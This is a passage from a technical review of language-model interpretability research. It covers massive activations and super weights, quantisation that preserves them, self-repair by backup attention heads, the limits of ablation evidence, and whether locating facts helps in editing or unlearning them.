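| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

OLMo-2 7B isn't in the table because Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in it, so at least one released model of this size works without any.

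They found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. The damage tended to be worst where the spike appears suddenly, stays level and then disappears suddenly, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, the spike instead grows in several steps.

The method could produce part of this pattern. Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations only at the layer where they first appeared. If a model builds a massive activation over several layers, the later layers can add most of it back, so a small loss of performance might mean only that the intervention removed little of it. Zeroing the same channels after every layer would test this.

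### How massive activations grow during training

McClendon and colleagues (October 2026) studied how massive activations form, both in small models they trained and in saved checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In their 51-million-parameter model, nearly every sizeable channel at the sink token grew and then shrank during training, and the massive activation was the extreme case of this pattern.

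Weight decay explains much of the turnaround. The researchers took a checkpoint from near the peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the normal schedule. The massive activation was noisier, and levelled off instead of falling when the learning rate was constant.

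Stronger weight decay also made the peak earlier and lower. The peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so making the decay four times as strong halves the peak. A simple balance gives this result. Suppose training pushes an activation of size m upwards at a rate of c/m, where c is a constant, while weight decay pulls it down at a rate of λm. Growth stops when the two are equal:

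c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

McClendon and colleagues chose the c/m form to fit the measured peaks, so the peaks alone can't confirm it. But when there is little decay, a push of c/m also makes m grow with the square root of time. They found that the weights feeding the massive activation grew this way before the peak.

The balance doesn't explain the decline, because those weights kept growing, from a total length of 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation they produced per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues did not establish why it fell.

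In the larger models, the sink token's activation gradually becomes concentrated in a few channels during training. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 in Pythia-410M, the three largest channels' share of the token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. At step 16,000, removing any one of these channels lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

Chen and colleagues propose that large values may also help training. Every token that attends to the sink sends gradients back to it, and these could add up to a very large update. Normalisation divides the gradient by the root mean square of the token's vector, so a larger vector receives a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues tested this proposal by removing large channels one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, at 0.89 to 0.95. But the test was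 narrow, because removing even the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5%.

If this explanation is right, a spike could be useful during training even if its size serves no purpose in the finished model. The finished model would still depend on the spike, because the other weights were trained alongside it.

### Keeping the spike when compressing a model

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its numbers in fewer bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, places evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest values and rounds each value to the nearest level. Eight bits give 256 levels, which are 0.008 apart for values between −1 and 1. If one value is 1,000, the levels are almost 4 apart, and nearly all the ordinary values round to the same level.

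Yu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the massive activation with the median before quantising and restoring the original value afterwards in 16-bit precision. They compared this with plain rounding and with SmoothQuant, which rescales every activation channel using sample text. Weights and activations were both 8-bit. The last column is calculated from their perplexities on WikiText-2.

| Model | 16-bit | Plain 8-bit | SmoothQuant | 8-bit, massive activation kept | Share of the damage avoided by keeping it |
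|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.71 | 5.74 | 60% |
| Llama 13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.13 | 5.15 | 45% |
| Llama 30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.20 | 4.22 | 45% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | – | 10.23 | 84% |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | – | 7.80 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | – | 5.31 | 14% |

Keeping one number was nearly as good as SmoothQuant in the Llama models. Yu and colleagues report higher percentages for these models (71% to 83% across two text collections) because they measure the improvement as a share of SmoothQuant's. SmoothQuant doesn't work on OLMo, whose normalisation has no adjustable gains. Yu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's learned gains may already suppress the spike. They simulated the 8-bit format with 16-bit arithmetic, so the experiment measures accuracy, not speed.

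For 4-bit weights, Yu and colleagues clip the unusually large weights, quantise the rest and restore the super weight at 16 bits. Quantising weights in larger blocks normally lowers accuracy, because one outlier widens the spacing between quantised values for the whole block, but with this method accuracy fell more slowly as the blocks grew. Although they present their approach as needing no data, they chose the clipping threshold with 500 examples from WikiText-2. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from restoring the super weight rather than clipping the others.

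Other compression methods already protected super weights without singling them out. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ, which scales up important channels before rounding, multiplied Llama 7B's super weight by 12. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights (more than 3 million in a model of this size) at 16 bits, and these always included the super weight. Putzky and colleagues instead keep the whole down-projection matrix at 8 bits when they detect a super weight in it, and further compression reduces this to about 6.5 bits per weight.

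*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the super weight's neighbours need protection too. It examines SeedLM, a method that compresses weights in small blocks. SeedLM reproduced the super weight but also added part of its value to neighbouring weights that should have been close to zero. Those neighbours are in the same column, so the huge hidden-unit activation multiplies their errors too. If that activation is 500, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.5, more than twice the size of a typical activation in LLaMA2-7B.

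One such column accounted for about 30% of the increase in loss that SeedLM caused in Llama-2-7B (0.020 of 0.067). Keeping four columns at 16 bits added only 0.00003 bits to the average size of a weight. Flagging every column whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times its median recovered the known super weights of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B without running any text through the models.

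## Why ablation misses parts that have backups

Removing a super weight breaks the model because no other part compensates for the loss. Ablation works less well on a part that has a backup. Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), the larger of two numbers, and a and b are both 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither part matters.

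Researchers call the gap between joint and separate damage an interaction effect:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing a − damage from removing b

In this example, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the output were a + b, removing both parts would lower it by 2, the sum of the separate reductions, and the interaction would be 0. Testing parts one at a time is therefore enough only when interactions are small.

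### The name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-studied backups are in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023). In this task, the model has to complete a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary".

Several early heads detect that "John" appears twice and pass this information to the end of the sentence. There, three heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while two negative name movers lower it. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, also attend to "Mary" but contribute much less in the intact model.

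*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports what happens to the margin between the two names when these heads are set to zero. The intact margin is 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from separate removals | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added up. For a random set of 11 heads, the two figures are about equal. If we treat the name movers and the backups as two parts, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

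Even without all 11 heads, the model keeps about half of its margin and gets 71% of the prompts right. Other components must therefore help too. Each head's direct contribution, meaning what it adds to the margin without going through later blocks, gives some idea of where the help comes from:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
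| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Final margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other 133 heads' contribution rose by 1.16, so the known backups supplied only about half of the compensation from attention heads. The rest came from heads that, on balance, had pushed the output towards the wrong name. These heads might have started pushing it towards the right name or just stopped pushing it away.

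### Earlier explanations

This partial recovery is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it at the level of whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed an attention layer from Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, later attention layers contributed more. They also found that late feed-forward blocks push down the model's leading prediction.

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), attributed part of the effect to normalisation. Removing a head can shrink a token's vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains.

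They attributed another part of the self-repair to a few late neurons that normally oppose a head's contribution and oppose it less once the head is ablated. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, they concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Removing the main heads first

Conditional co-ablation looks for backups by testing every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after the main heads have gone. A backup should matter much more the second time. The procedure has these steps:

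1. Choose the main set, such as the three name movers.
2. Run the intact model on some prompts and record its logits.
3. Remove each of the other heads on its own and measure how much the logits change.
4. Remove the main set and record the new logits.
5. With the main set still missing, remove each of the other heads again and measure the change from the logits in step 4.
6. Subtract each head's result in step 3 from its result in step 5, and rank the heads by the difference.

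The size of a change covers the whole vocabulary. If v(t) is the change in token t's logit and p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives the token, then

size = sum over all tokens of p(t) × (v(t) − average v)²

where the average also weights each token by p(t). The size is zero if every logit moves by the same amount, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method needs no gradients and no list of right answers.

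*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that the second test is necessary. A small change to the opening example shows why. Let a be 1 and b be 0.9, and add a part c that is also 0.9 but doesn't affect the output, which is still max(a, b).

In the intact network, b and c have the same activation, and the output doesn't change when a researcher slightly changes or removes either one. Any score based on these measurements must rate b and c equally. But once a has been removed, removing b lowers the output from 0.9 to 0, while removing c still has no effect.

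So no score computed separately for each part of the intact model can always be used to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. The intact model may still contain clues, because the proof doesn't cover scores that compare parts with each other, and real backups are rarely perfectly dormant.

### How well it finds the backups

The main test measures how well each method ranks the eight known backups above GPT-2 small's other heads, excluding the name movers. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

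| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Same, after removing the wrong three heads | 0.40 |
| Size of the change in step 5 alone | 0.758 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |

The wrong sets were a demanding control because the researchers tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. Removing these sets did not make the backups stand out, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

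Normalisation doesn't explain it either. When the researchers fixed the normalisation divisors at their intact values, the AUC rose to 0.983.

The last row of the table shows that heads in the intact model whose outputs are large on the same prompts as the name movers' outputs are likely to be backups. Ranking heads instead by how strongly they attend to the right name scored 0.96, also without any ablation, but a researcher has to know what name movers do before choosing that measure.

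Although the AUC is 0.941, only four of the eight known backups are in the top eight, and six are in the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be backups that nobody has labelled.

The original researchers identified the backups by removing the name movers, so the labels may favour a method that does the same thing. To address this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* adds a second set of five dormant heads, chosen only from attention patterns and other measurements on the intact model. Its AUC for finding these was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ordinary single-head ablation. Three of the five are also on the original list, so the two tests aren't fully independent.

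A head can rank high without repairing anything, so the researchers removed the name movers and froze the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model, which kept them from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, possibly because other heads compensated for the freezing.

Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. This is good evidence that the chosen heads take part in the repair. However, the size of the loss is a poor way to identify backups, because freezing the top eight heads from a gradient-based score caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a known backup.

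The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In 12 tests covering four types of head in GPT-2 small, the score's rank correlation with measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

In eight other models, the researchers removed the main heads for continuing repeated sequences along with ten more heads. When they chose the ten by conditional co-ablation, the removal did on average 6.7 times as much damage as when they chose them at random. The average was 6.9 times when they used a gradient-based score from the intact model, so the second round of ablations gave no overall advantage in these models.

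### Repair as a standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair differently. In their view, the parts that seem to compensate for an ablation were already responding to the removed part, and many were counteracting it. When its signal disappears, they stop counteracting it, which looks like compensation.

To test the idea, they change the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Their task is to judge whether a statement is true or false, and each statement has a partner with the opposite answer. In each of four models, they identify one or two neurons, the core, that account for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core to a chosen dose λ:

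activation = midpoint + (λ / 2) × (value on this statement − value on its partner)

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 6, so a dose of λ sets the activation on the true statement to 6 + 4λ. A dose of +1 leaves it at 10, and a dose of −1 changes it to 2, the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it to 6, and the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

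On this scale, zeroing the neuron is a dose of −1.5, which is a bigger disturbance than switching it to the opposite answer.

For each unit after the core, Ahmad and colleagues measure how far the margin falls when that unit takes the value it would have on the partner statement. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at dose 0, and the slope γ describes how it responds to the core. The numbers below are invented, with own = 1 and γ = −3.

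| Dose | State of the core | Unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −2 |
| 0 | No signal about the answer | +1 |
| −1 | Signal for the opposite answer | +4 |

A researcher who removed the core's signal would see this unit go from opposing the right answer to supporting it. The unit would have followed the same rule throughout, even though it would look like a backup that had just switched on.

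Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, but a counterweight can still support the right answer. One direction they found in a Mistral-7B attention head has an own contribution of 0.302 at dose 0 and a slope of −0.083. The line puts its contribution at 0.219 in the intact model, so the direction helps in both cases.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has the opposite pattern, with an own contribution of −1.790 and a slope of −1.162. On the line, its contribution is −2.95 in the intact model and still −0.63 at dose −1. The neuron opposes the answer throughout, and the apparent repair is only the neuron opposing it less strongly.

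### How good the line is

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of those were counterweights, and the other 16 had positive slopes, so they passed on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the 81 were not a random sample.

Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 units as following the straight-line law, but the test checks only that the slope is not zero. A unit that did nothing until the signal was nearly gone, then switched on, would also pass.

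For better evidence, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. For the typical unit, the prediction was off by 9% of that unit's range.

These figures don't rule out a switch. Suppose a unit contributes nothing from dose +1 to dose 0, then rises steadily to 1 at dose −1. A line fitted to the three main doses would still explain 89% of the variance at the two held-out doses, and its predictions would be off by 8% of the range.

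Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that predicting doses between fitted points shows only that the response is smooth. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out points with about a quarter of the line's squared error, relative to measurement noise. The line doesn't apply beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off.

The weights provide some independent support for the claim that the connection exists before any ablation. The more closely a unit's input weights line up with what the core writes, the larger its slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the alignment predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, and it can't predict whether the slope is positive or negative.

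Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the core could influence followed the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.886, belonged to a negative name mover, which suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. It was nearly three times the combined slopes of the five backups that followed the line.

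### Where the two accounts differ

In both accounts, the effect of removing one part depends on whether another is present. They differ on what the second part was doing before the removal. Conditional co-ablation looks for parts that were dormant, while in the dose account the response was already there.

A unit can look dormant and still fit the dose account. If its own contribution is 1 and its slope is −1, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 at dose 0. An experiment with only those two conditions couldn't distinguish this unit from one that switches on.

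The methods also tend to pick out different parts. Conditional co-ablation ranks heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. If we treat the counterweight's invented contributions of −2 and +1 as removal effects, their squared sizes are 4 and 1. Its score would be 1 − 4 = −3, which would put it at the bottom of the list even though its change added 3 to the margin. A list of backups from this method can therefore omit much of the repair.

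One experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* supports part of the dose account. The researchers turned down the name movers in steps and measured how much the margin fell, on average, when they also removed a backup:

| Name movers' output removed | Extra drop from removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The values rise in almost equal steps from the start, with no sign of a threshold, as we would expect from a proportional response that is always active. But the backups already help in the intact model, so "released opposition" describes them poorly and fits the negative name movers better.

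The averages could also hide sudden switches, because they could still form a straight line if the switching point varied between backups or between prompts. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out units that are unconnected to the core in the intact model and activate only under ablation.

Settling the question would require measuring individual heads on individual prompts at many closely spaced doses between +1 and 0. A standing response would begin with the first small step, whereas a dormant backup would not change until the dose reached some threshold.

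Head 6 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small would be a good first head to retest, because two studies got different results for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a clear example of a dormant backup, since its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. In the dose experiment, its slope was only −0.012 and not reliably different from zero. The studies removed different heads and measured contributions differently, so they could both be right. Testing the head with the same intervention and the same measure would show whether it takes over.

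### Compression and model size

Both kinds of repair appear in Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They studied how well models withstand damage to retrieval heads, the heads that find the right name in the text and raise its logit. They divide the result of an ablation as follows:

fall in margin = direct contribution lost − released suppression − response of everything else − effect of normalisation

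When Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, repair restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and the net response of all the other components supplied 0.51. They call the second part the backup response, but it isn't direct evidence for dormant backups because it could include released suppression from heads and neurons they hadn't identified as suppressors.

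They then compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order. They removed enough from the retrieval heads to cause a similar direct loss in each. The last column shows the results when they also held the main suppressing and backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model.

| Model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in margin | Fall with those heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
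| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models had slightly larger margins after the damage than before. In the three larger ones, more than half of the loss reached the output. The change looks more like a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady trend.

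The larger models still repair some of the damage, since preventing the response made every result worse. But they have less suppression to release. The two main suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 from the margin in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B.

A single ablation could therefore understate a retrieval head's contribution much more in a small model than in a large one. Much of the research on self-repair uses GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, so the amount of repair found in that model may not be typical.

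The same problem affects compression. When Gupta and colleagues stored the retrieval heads' weights in 4 bits, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation among the sizes in between. A compression method that looks harmless in a small model may do more damage in a larger one.

They tested only this task, though, and deliberately left the suppressing heads uncompressed. When they instead removed half of the other heads at random, the amount of repair didn't change steadily with model size.

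### The cost of testing pairs and larger sets

There are soon too many combinations of parts to find backups by removing every combination. The times below are calculated from the runtimes in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which used one graphics processor and 48 prompts.

| Heads removed at once | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 tests, 3 seconds | 1,024 tests, 3 minutes |
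| 2 | 10,296 tests, 3.5 minutes | 523,776 tests, 26 hours |
| 3 | 487,344 tests, 2.7 hours | 178 million tests, 1 year |

The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small form a group of 11 heads, and testing every set of that size would take about 6 million years. Testing even pairs of single weights is impractical, because Llama 7B has about 22 billion billion pairs, which would take 7 billion years at 10 milliseconds each.

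Ablating parts in pairs can also miss backups. If the output is max(a, b, c) and all three parts equal 1, removing any one or two of them does not change the output.

Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this computation by removing the main set as a group. With three name movers and 141 other heads, it needs 283 ablation runs over the prompts. Testing each of the 141 heads with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and miss interactions among three or more heads. The pairwise version still reached an AUC of 0.927, so those interactions hardly mattered in this circuit. The whole conditional co-ablation procedure takes six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

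However, the researcher must already know at least part of the main set. Starting with just one of the three name movers also gave an AUC of 0.94. Including wrong heads does more harm than leaving out correct ones, and adding four wrong heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74.

When the main set is unknown, a researcher could find the heads that cause the most damage when removed alone, remove them as a group and test the rest again. This works if removing each main part alone does at least some damage. In the opening example, removing either part alone does none, so the search would have to start elsewhere, such as with heads that are active on the same prompts.

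## What a large drop in performance does not show

If removing a part causes a large drop in a model's performance, the model needs that part as long as everything else stays the same. The drop doesn't show that the part performs the lost function, that it stores the lost knowledge, that nothing else could replace it, or that it is the right part to retrain.

### A Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, an early home computer processor with 3,510 transistors, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

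Removing any one of 1,565 transistors from the chip had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some stopped only one, so a researcher might conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. Suppose only Donkey Kong, of the three games, uses a certain instruction. Removing a transistor needed for that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop any untested game that uses the instruction.

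If removing one part harms maths more than reading, maths may simply be easier to disrupt. For example, removing Qwen3's three super experts lowered its score on school maths problems far more than on ARC-Easy. This doesn't mean that the super experts do arithmetic, since a long written solution has many more chances to go wrong than a choice between four options. Neuropsychologists use double dissociation to rule out this kind of false conclusion.

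A double dissociation requires a second part, B, with the opposite effect. These scores are invented:

| | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 80% |
| A removed | 40% | 78% |
| B removed | 88% | 35% |

A difference in difficulty can't explain both results, because maths would have to be both easier and harder to disrupt than reading.

Even a double dissociation doesn't show what either part does. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a double dissociation, but neither transistor is specialised for a game. The result shows only that the two tasks depend on different parts.

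A general collapse in performance reveals even less than a specific failure. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* is a parable in which a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She selects the few with a specific display problem and finds that they all have a damaged video card. She can conclude that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works. She could not have linked the display to the video card by studying computers that wouldn't switch on at all.

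Removing a super weight disrupts the whole model. After researchers removed one from Mistral-7B, the model failed every test they gave it, so the result gives no reason to assign that weight to any one function.

A better choice of task can make removals more informative. Jonas and Kording suggest that their results would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a game. The equivalent for a language model is to use matched prompts that differ in one detail, as in the names task.

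The comparison with a chip may also be too pessimistic. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the brain of a large mammal has far more specialised parts than the processor does, and the same could be true of a language model. Li and Subramani found that removing the circuit of neurons for a task reduced performance on that task much more than removing another task's circuit did.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

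If removing a layer makes a model forget that the Space Needle is in Seattle, it is natural to think that the layer stores the fact, and that changing the fact means editing that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with causal tracing, which damages the input and then restores one part of the computation:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In their example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
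2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original feed-forward outputs for one token in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability comes back:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability)

If the restored probability is 0.5, the tracing effect is 0.54. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every token and layer shows where the model carries information about the answer.

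They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes one down-projection matrix to make the model give a new, false answer. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. They tried 652 facts at nine layers of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

A large tracing effect at a layer does not show that editing that layer will work well. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" compared tracing effects with edit success in GPT-J. The correlation was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Locating facts by setting feed-forward outputs to zero gave similar results, so a large drop under ablation does not show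 where to edit either.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest.

However, tracing added little even when the choice of layer left most of the variation in editing success unexplained. When Hase and colleagues measured success on paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the variation explained in the main success score.

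Their suggested explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers contribute. This fits how the residual stream adds up the blocks' outputs. If several layers together add 10 to the score for "Seattle", an edit that adds 15 to the score for "Portland" could give "Portland" the higher score, whether the edit is in an earlier layer or a later one.

Later results suggest that tracing may be better at finding a generally useful region than at finding the best layer for a particular fact. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden words rather than always predicting the next one. Tracing and zero ablation identified nearly the same layers, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 in two models. In LLaDA, tracing also matched the layers where editing worked best, with a correlation of 0.98. The match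 was weaker in the other model, Dream, and Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by testing them directly.

Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, while the other study compared averages over many facts, so the two results are compatible. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best layer for editing. If so, predicting a separate layer for each fact would improve editing only a little.

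*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a small benefit from tracing in models that handle images as well as text. Edits to layers chosen by tracing succeeded 95.22% of the time, compared with 94.77% for edits to the last three layers. But the last layers are a weak baseline, since ROME did worst in GPT-J when it edited the last layer.

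A successful edit is also poor evidence that a model stores something at the edited location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) looked for the attention heads that control whether Alpaca-7B answers truthfully. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish true from false answers using that head's activations, then picked the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding a fixed vector to the output of each of these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

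This apparently strong evidence weakened when the researchers replaced the fixed vectors with changes trained to work as well as possible. Random sets of heads then often did as well as the chosen set. When the researchers tested 24 random heads one at a time, five each worked as well as adjusting all the heads together. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, but other heads could clearly be used to control truthfulness too.

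The strongest case for localisation comes from models in which researchers chose in advance where to put the facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

They then used existing methods to make the models forget three of the groups, and checked whether the methods mainly changed the weights that held that information. The best method for email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It made the model appear to forget the addresses but barely targeted the weights that held them.

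A simple method that was given the locations of the weights to change scored 0.915, which is unsurprising. Its edits also lasted better. After further training on other people's details, the model leaked fewer of the forgotten email addresses than with any other method. For numerical details, such as phone numbers, the method only matched SimNPO.

Knowing the location can therefore help a researcher remove information more thoroughly, at least in these models. But the informed method and SimNPO differ in more than which weights they change. Using the informed method on a random set of weights of the same size would isolate the effect of location. Ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to chosen weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that facts learned this way may not be very localised.

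Location may matter more for some tasks than for others. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), circuits made mostly of attention heads change drastically during further training, while circuits for factual knowledge, which are mostly in feed-forward blocks, are more stable. A location found before that training would then stay useful for longer when the target is a fact. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as just one input in deciding which weights to update, which seems right.

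### Repairing a model without the old weight

An informal experiment on OLMo-1B, reported in the independent blog post mentioned earlier, suggests that a super weight may be replaceable even if the model collapses without it. Setting the weight at [1764, 1710] in layer 1 to zero raised the average loss from 2.86 to 7.97.

He then froze the damaged model and added one trainable list of numbers to row 1764 of the same matrix. He trained this patch for 400 steps on a laptop to make the damaged model's predictions match the original's. The loss fell to 3.23, which undid about 93% of the increase. The damaged model had completed "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean", while the repaired model completed it with "Japan".

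The patch was very different from the original row. It was about 2.6 times as long (3.01 compared with 1.14), and the cosine between the two was only about 0.13, so the part of the patch that points along the original row is about a third of the row's length. Keeping only the patch's 16 largest entries also reduced performance considerably, so the repair depended on many small changes.

The patch result is decent evidence that, after some retraining, other weights can do most of what the super weight did. It doesn't show that another channel could replace channel 1764, because the patch could write only to that channel, the same one as the super weight. The patch may also have strengthened the other super weight listed for that row, in column 8041. Removing both weights and training a patch in a different row would be a stricter test.

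The experiment took about 16 hours and measured performance on one small sample of text, so the 93% figure is only a rough guide. The repaired model's perplexity was still 25.2, compared with 17.4 for the original model. The ablation result still stands, since the damaged model couldn't recover until the patch was trained.

### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only the few highly important weights is an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task. They froze almost all of OLMo-1B and trained only those weights on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions. They also tried LoRA, a common method that trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a full weight matrix, so every entry can change.

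| What they trained | Trainable numbers | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Top 100 "super weights" | 100 | 25.30% |
| Top 4,096 "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so training the selected weights destroyed the model's ability to answer the questions. Training the same number of random weights slightly improved it. The collapse also occurred in OLMo-7B.

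Most of the selected weights were probably not super weights, though. Subramanian and colleagues say in their methods section that they chose the weights with the largest magnitudes, but in their limitations section they say that they used the positions Yu and colleagues had found from activation spikes. The second description can't be right for the whole experiment, because Yu and colleagues list only two such positions in OLMo-1B. Even across 1,000 texts, Subramanian and colleagues found only 58 positions that produced the largest spikes, so most of the 4,096 weights must have been chosen another way.

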